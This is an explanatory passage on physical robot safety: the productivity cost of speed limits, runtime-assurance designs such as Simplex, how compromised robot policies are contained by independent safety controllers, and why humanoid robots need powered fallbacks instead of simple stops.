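Safety limits slow a robot down even when nobody attacks it. A one-metre move takes half a second at 2 metres a second and 4 seconds at the reduced speed of 0.25 metres a second. If the arm makes 1,000 of its 10,000 daily picks at reduced speed, and each includes one such move, it loses almost an hour a day. A fence avoids most of this delay, but it takes up floor space and stops people from working beside the arm.

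Runtime assurance has its own drawbacks. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters, which adjust each command instead of switching controllers, can make a robot's commands jitter. Simplex lets the learned controller run only in situations from which engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover, and a cautious proof excludes many situations that are actually safe. Jäger and colleagues suggest having several safe controllers and choosing between them to suit the situation, which gives the learned controller more freedom. Better sensors also help, because the gate has to allow for fewer possibilities.

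An altered policy can repeatedly output unsafe motions, but the safety controller will stop the arm each time, so the attack causes lost work instead of injuries. Staff under pressure to ship orders may be tempted to loosen the limits, so after repeated stops, someone should inspect the server before anyone changes a setting.

### Robots that can't simply stop

The warehouse arm is bolted to the floor, and its brakes hold it in place when the power goes off. Its gripper must also keep hold of its load during a stop, because the Machinery Regulation also forbids held pieces from falling. A mobile robot carrying a heavy load raised high may tip over if it brakes hard, or may stop where it blocks a fire exit. A humanoid that loses motor power while walking can fall on someone.

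The fallback for a humanoid therefore has to keep it balanced while it steps to a stable position or lowers itself to the ground. This requires working motors, balance sensors and a computer, so cutting the power is no longer a safe last resort. The fallback is also harder to verify than a brake, because whether it works depends on the floor, the load and any recent push. An altered policy could make the robot lean so far that no safe action is left, so the fallback has to take over earlier and restrict ordinary movement more.

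A safety system is also harder to keep independent of the policy on a humanoid than on an arm. An arm's safety system can sit in a separate cabinet beside it, but a humanoid has to carry the second computer, the extra sensors and the power for both. If a builder saves weight by running the policy and the balance controller on one computer, an intruder on that computer has access to both.

Standards also cover these robots less well. ISO 10218's part on complete installations doesn't cover the hazards of moving on a mobile platform, or service robots in places open to the public. Jäger and colleagues' results suggest that a verified fallback can work for a mobile robot following a path, but they are weak evidence about a robot that has to balance. Until builders have better evidence, distance is the most dependable protection. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone up to about 1.7 metres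 away by falling over, and further if it is moving or its arms are outstretched, so people need to stay well beyond that.
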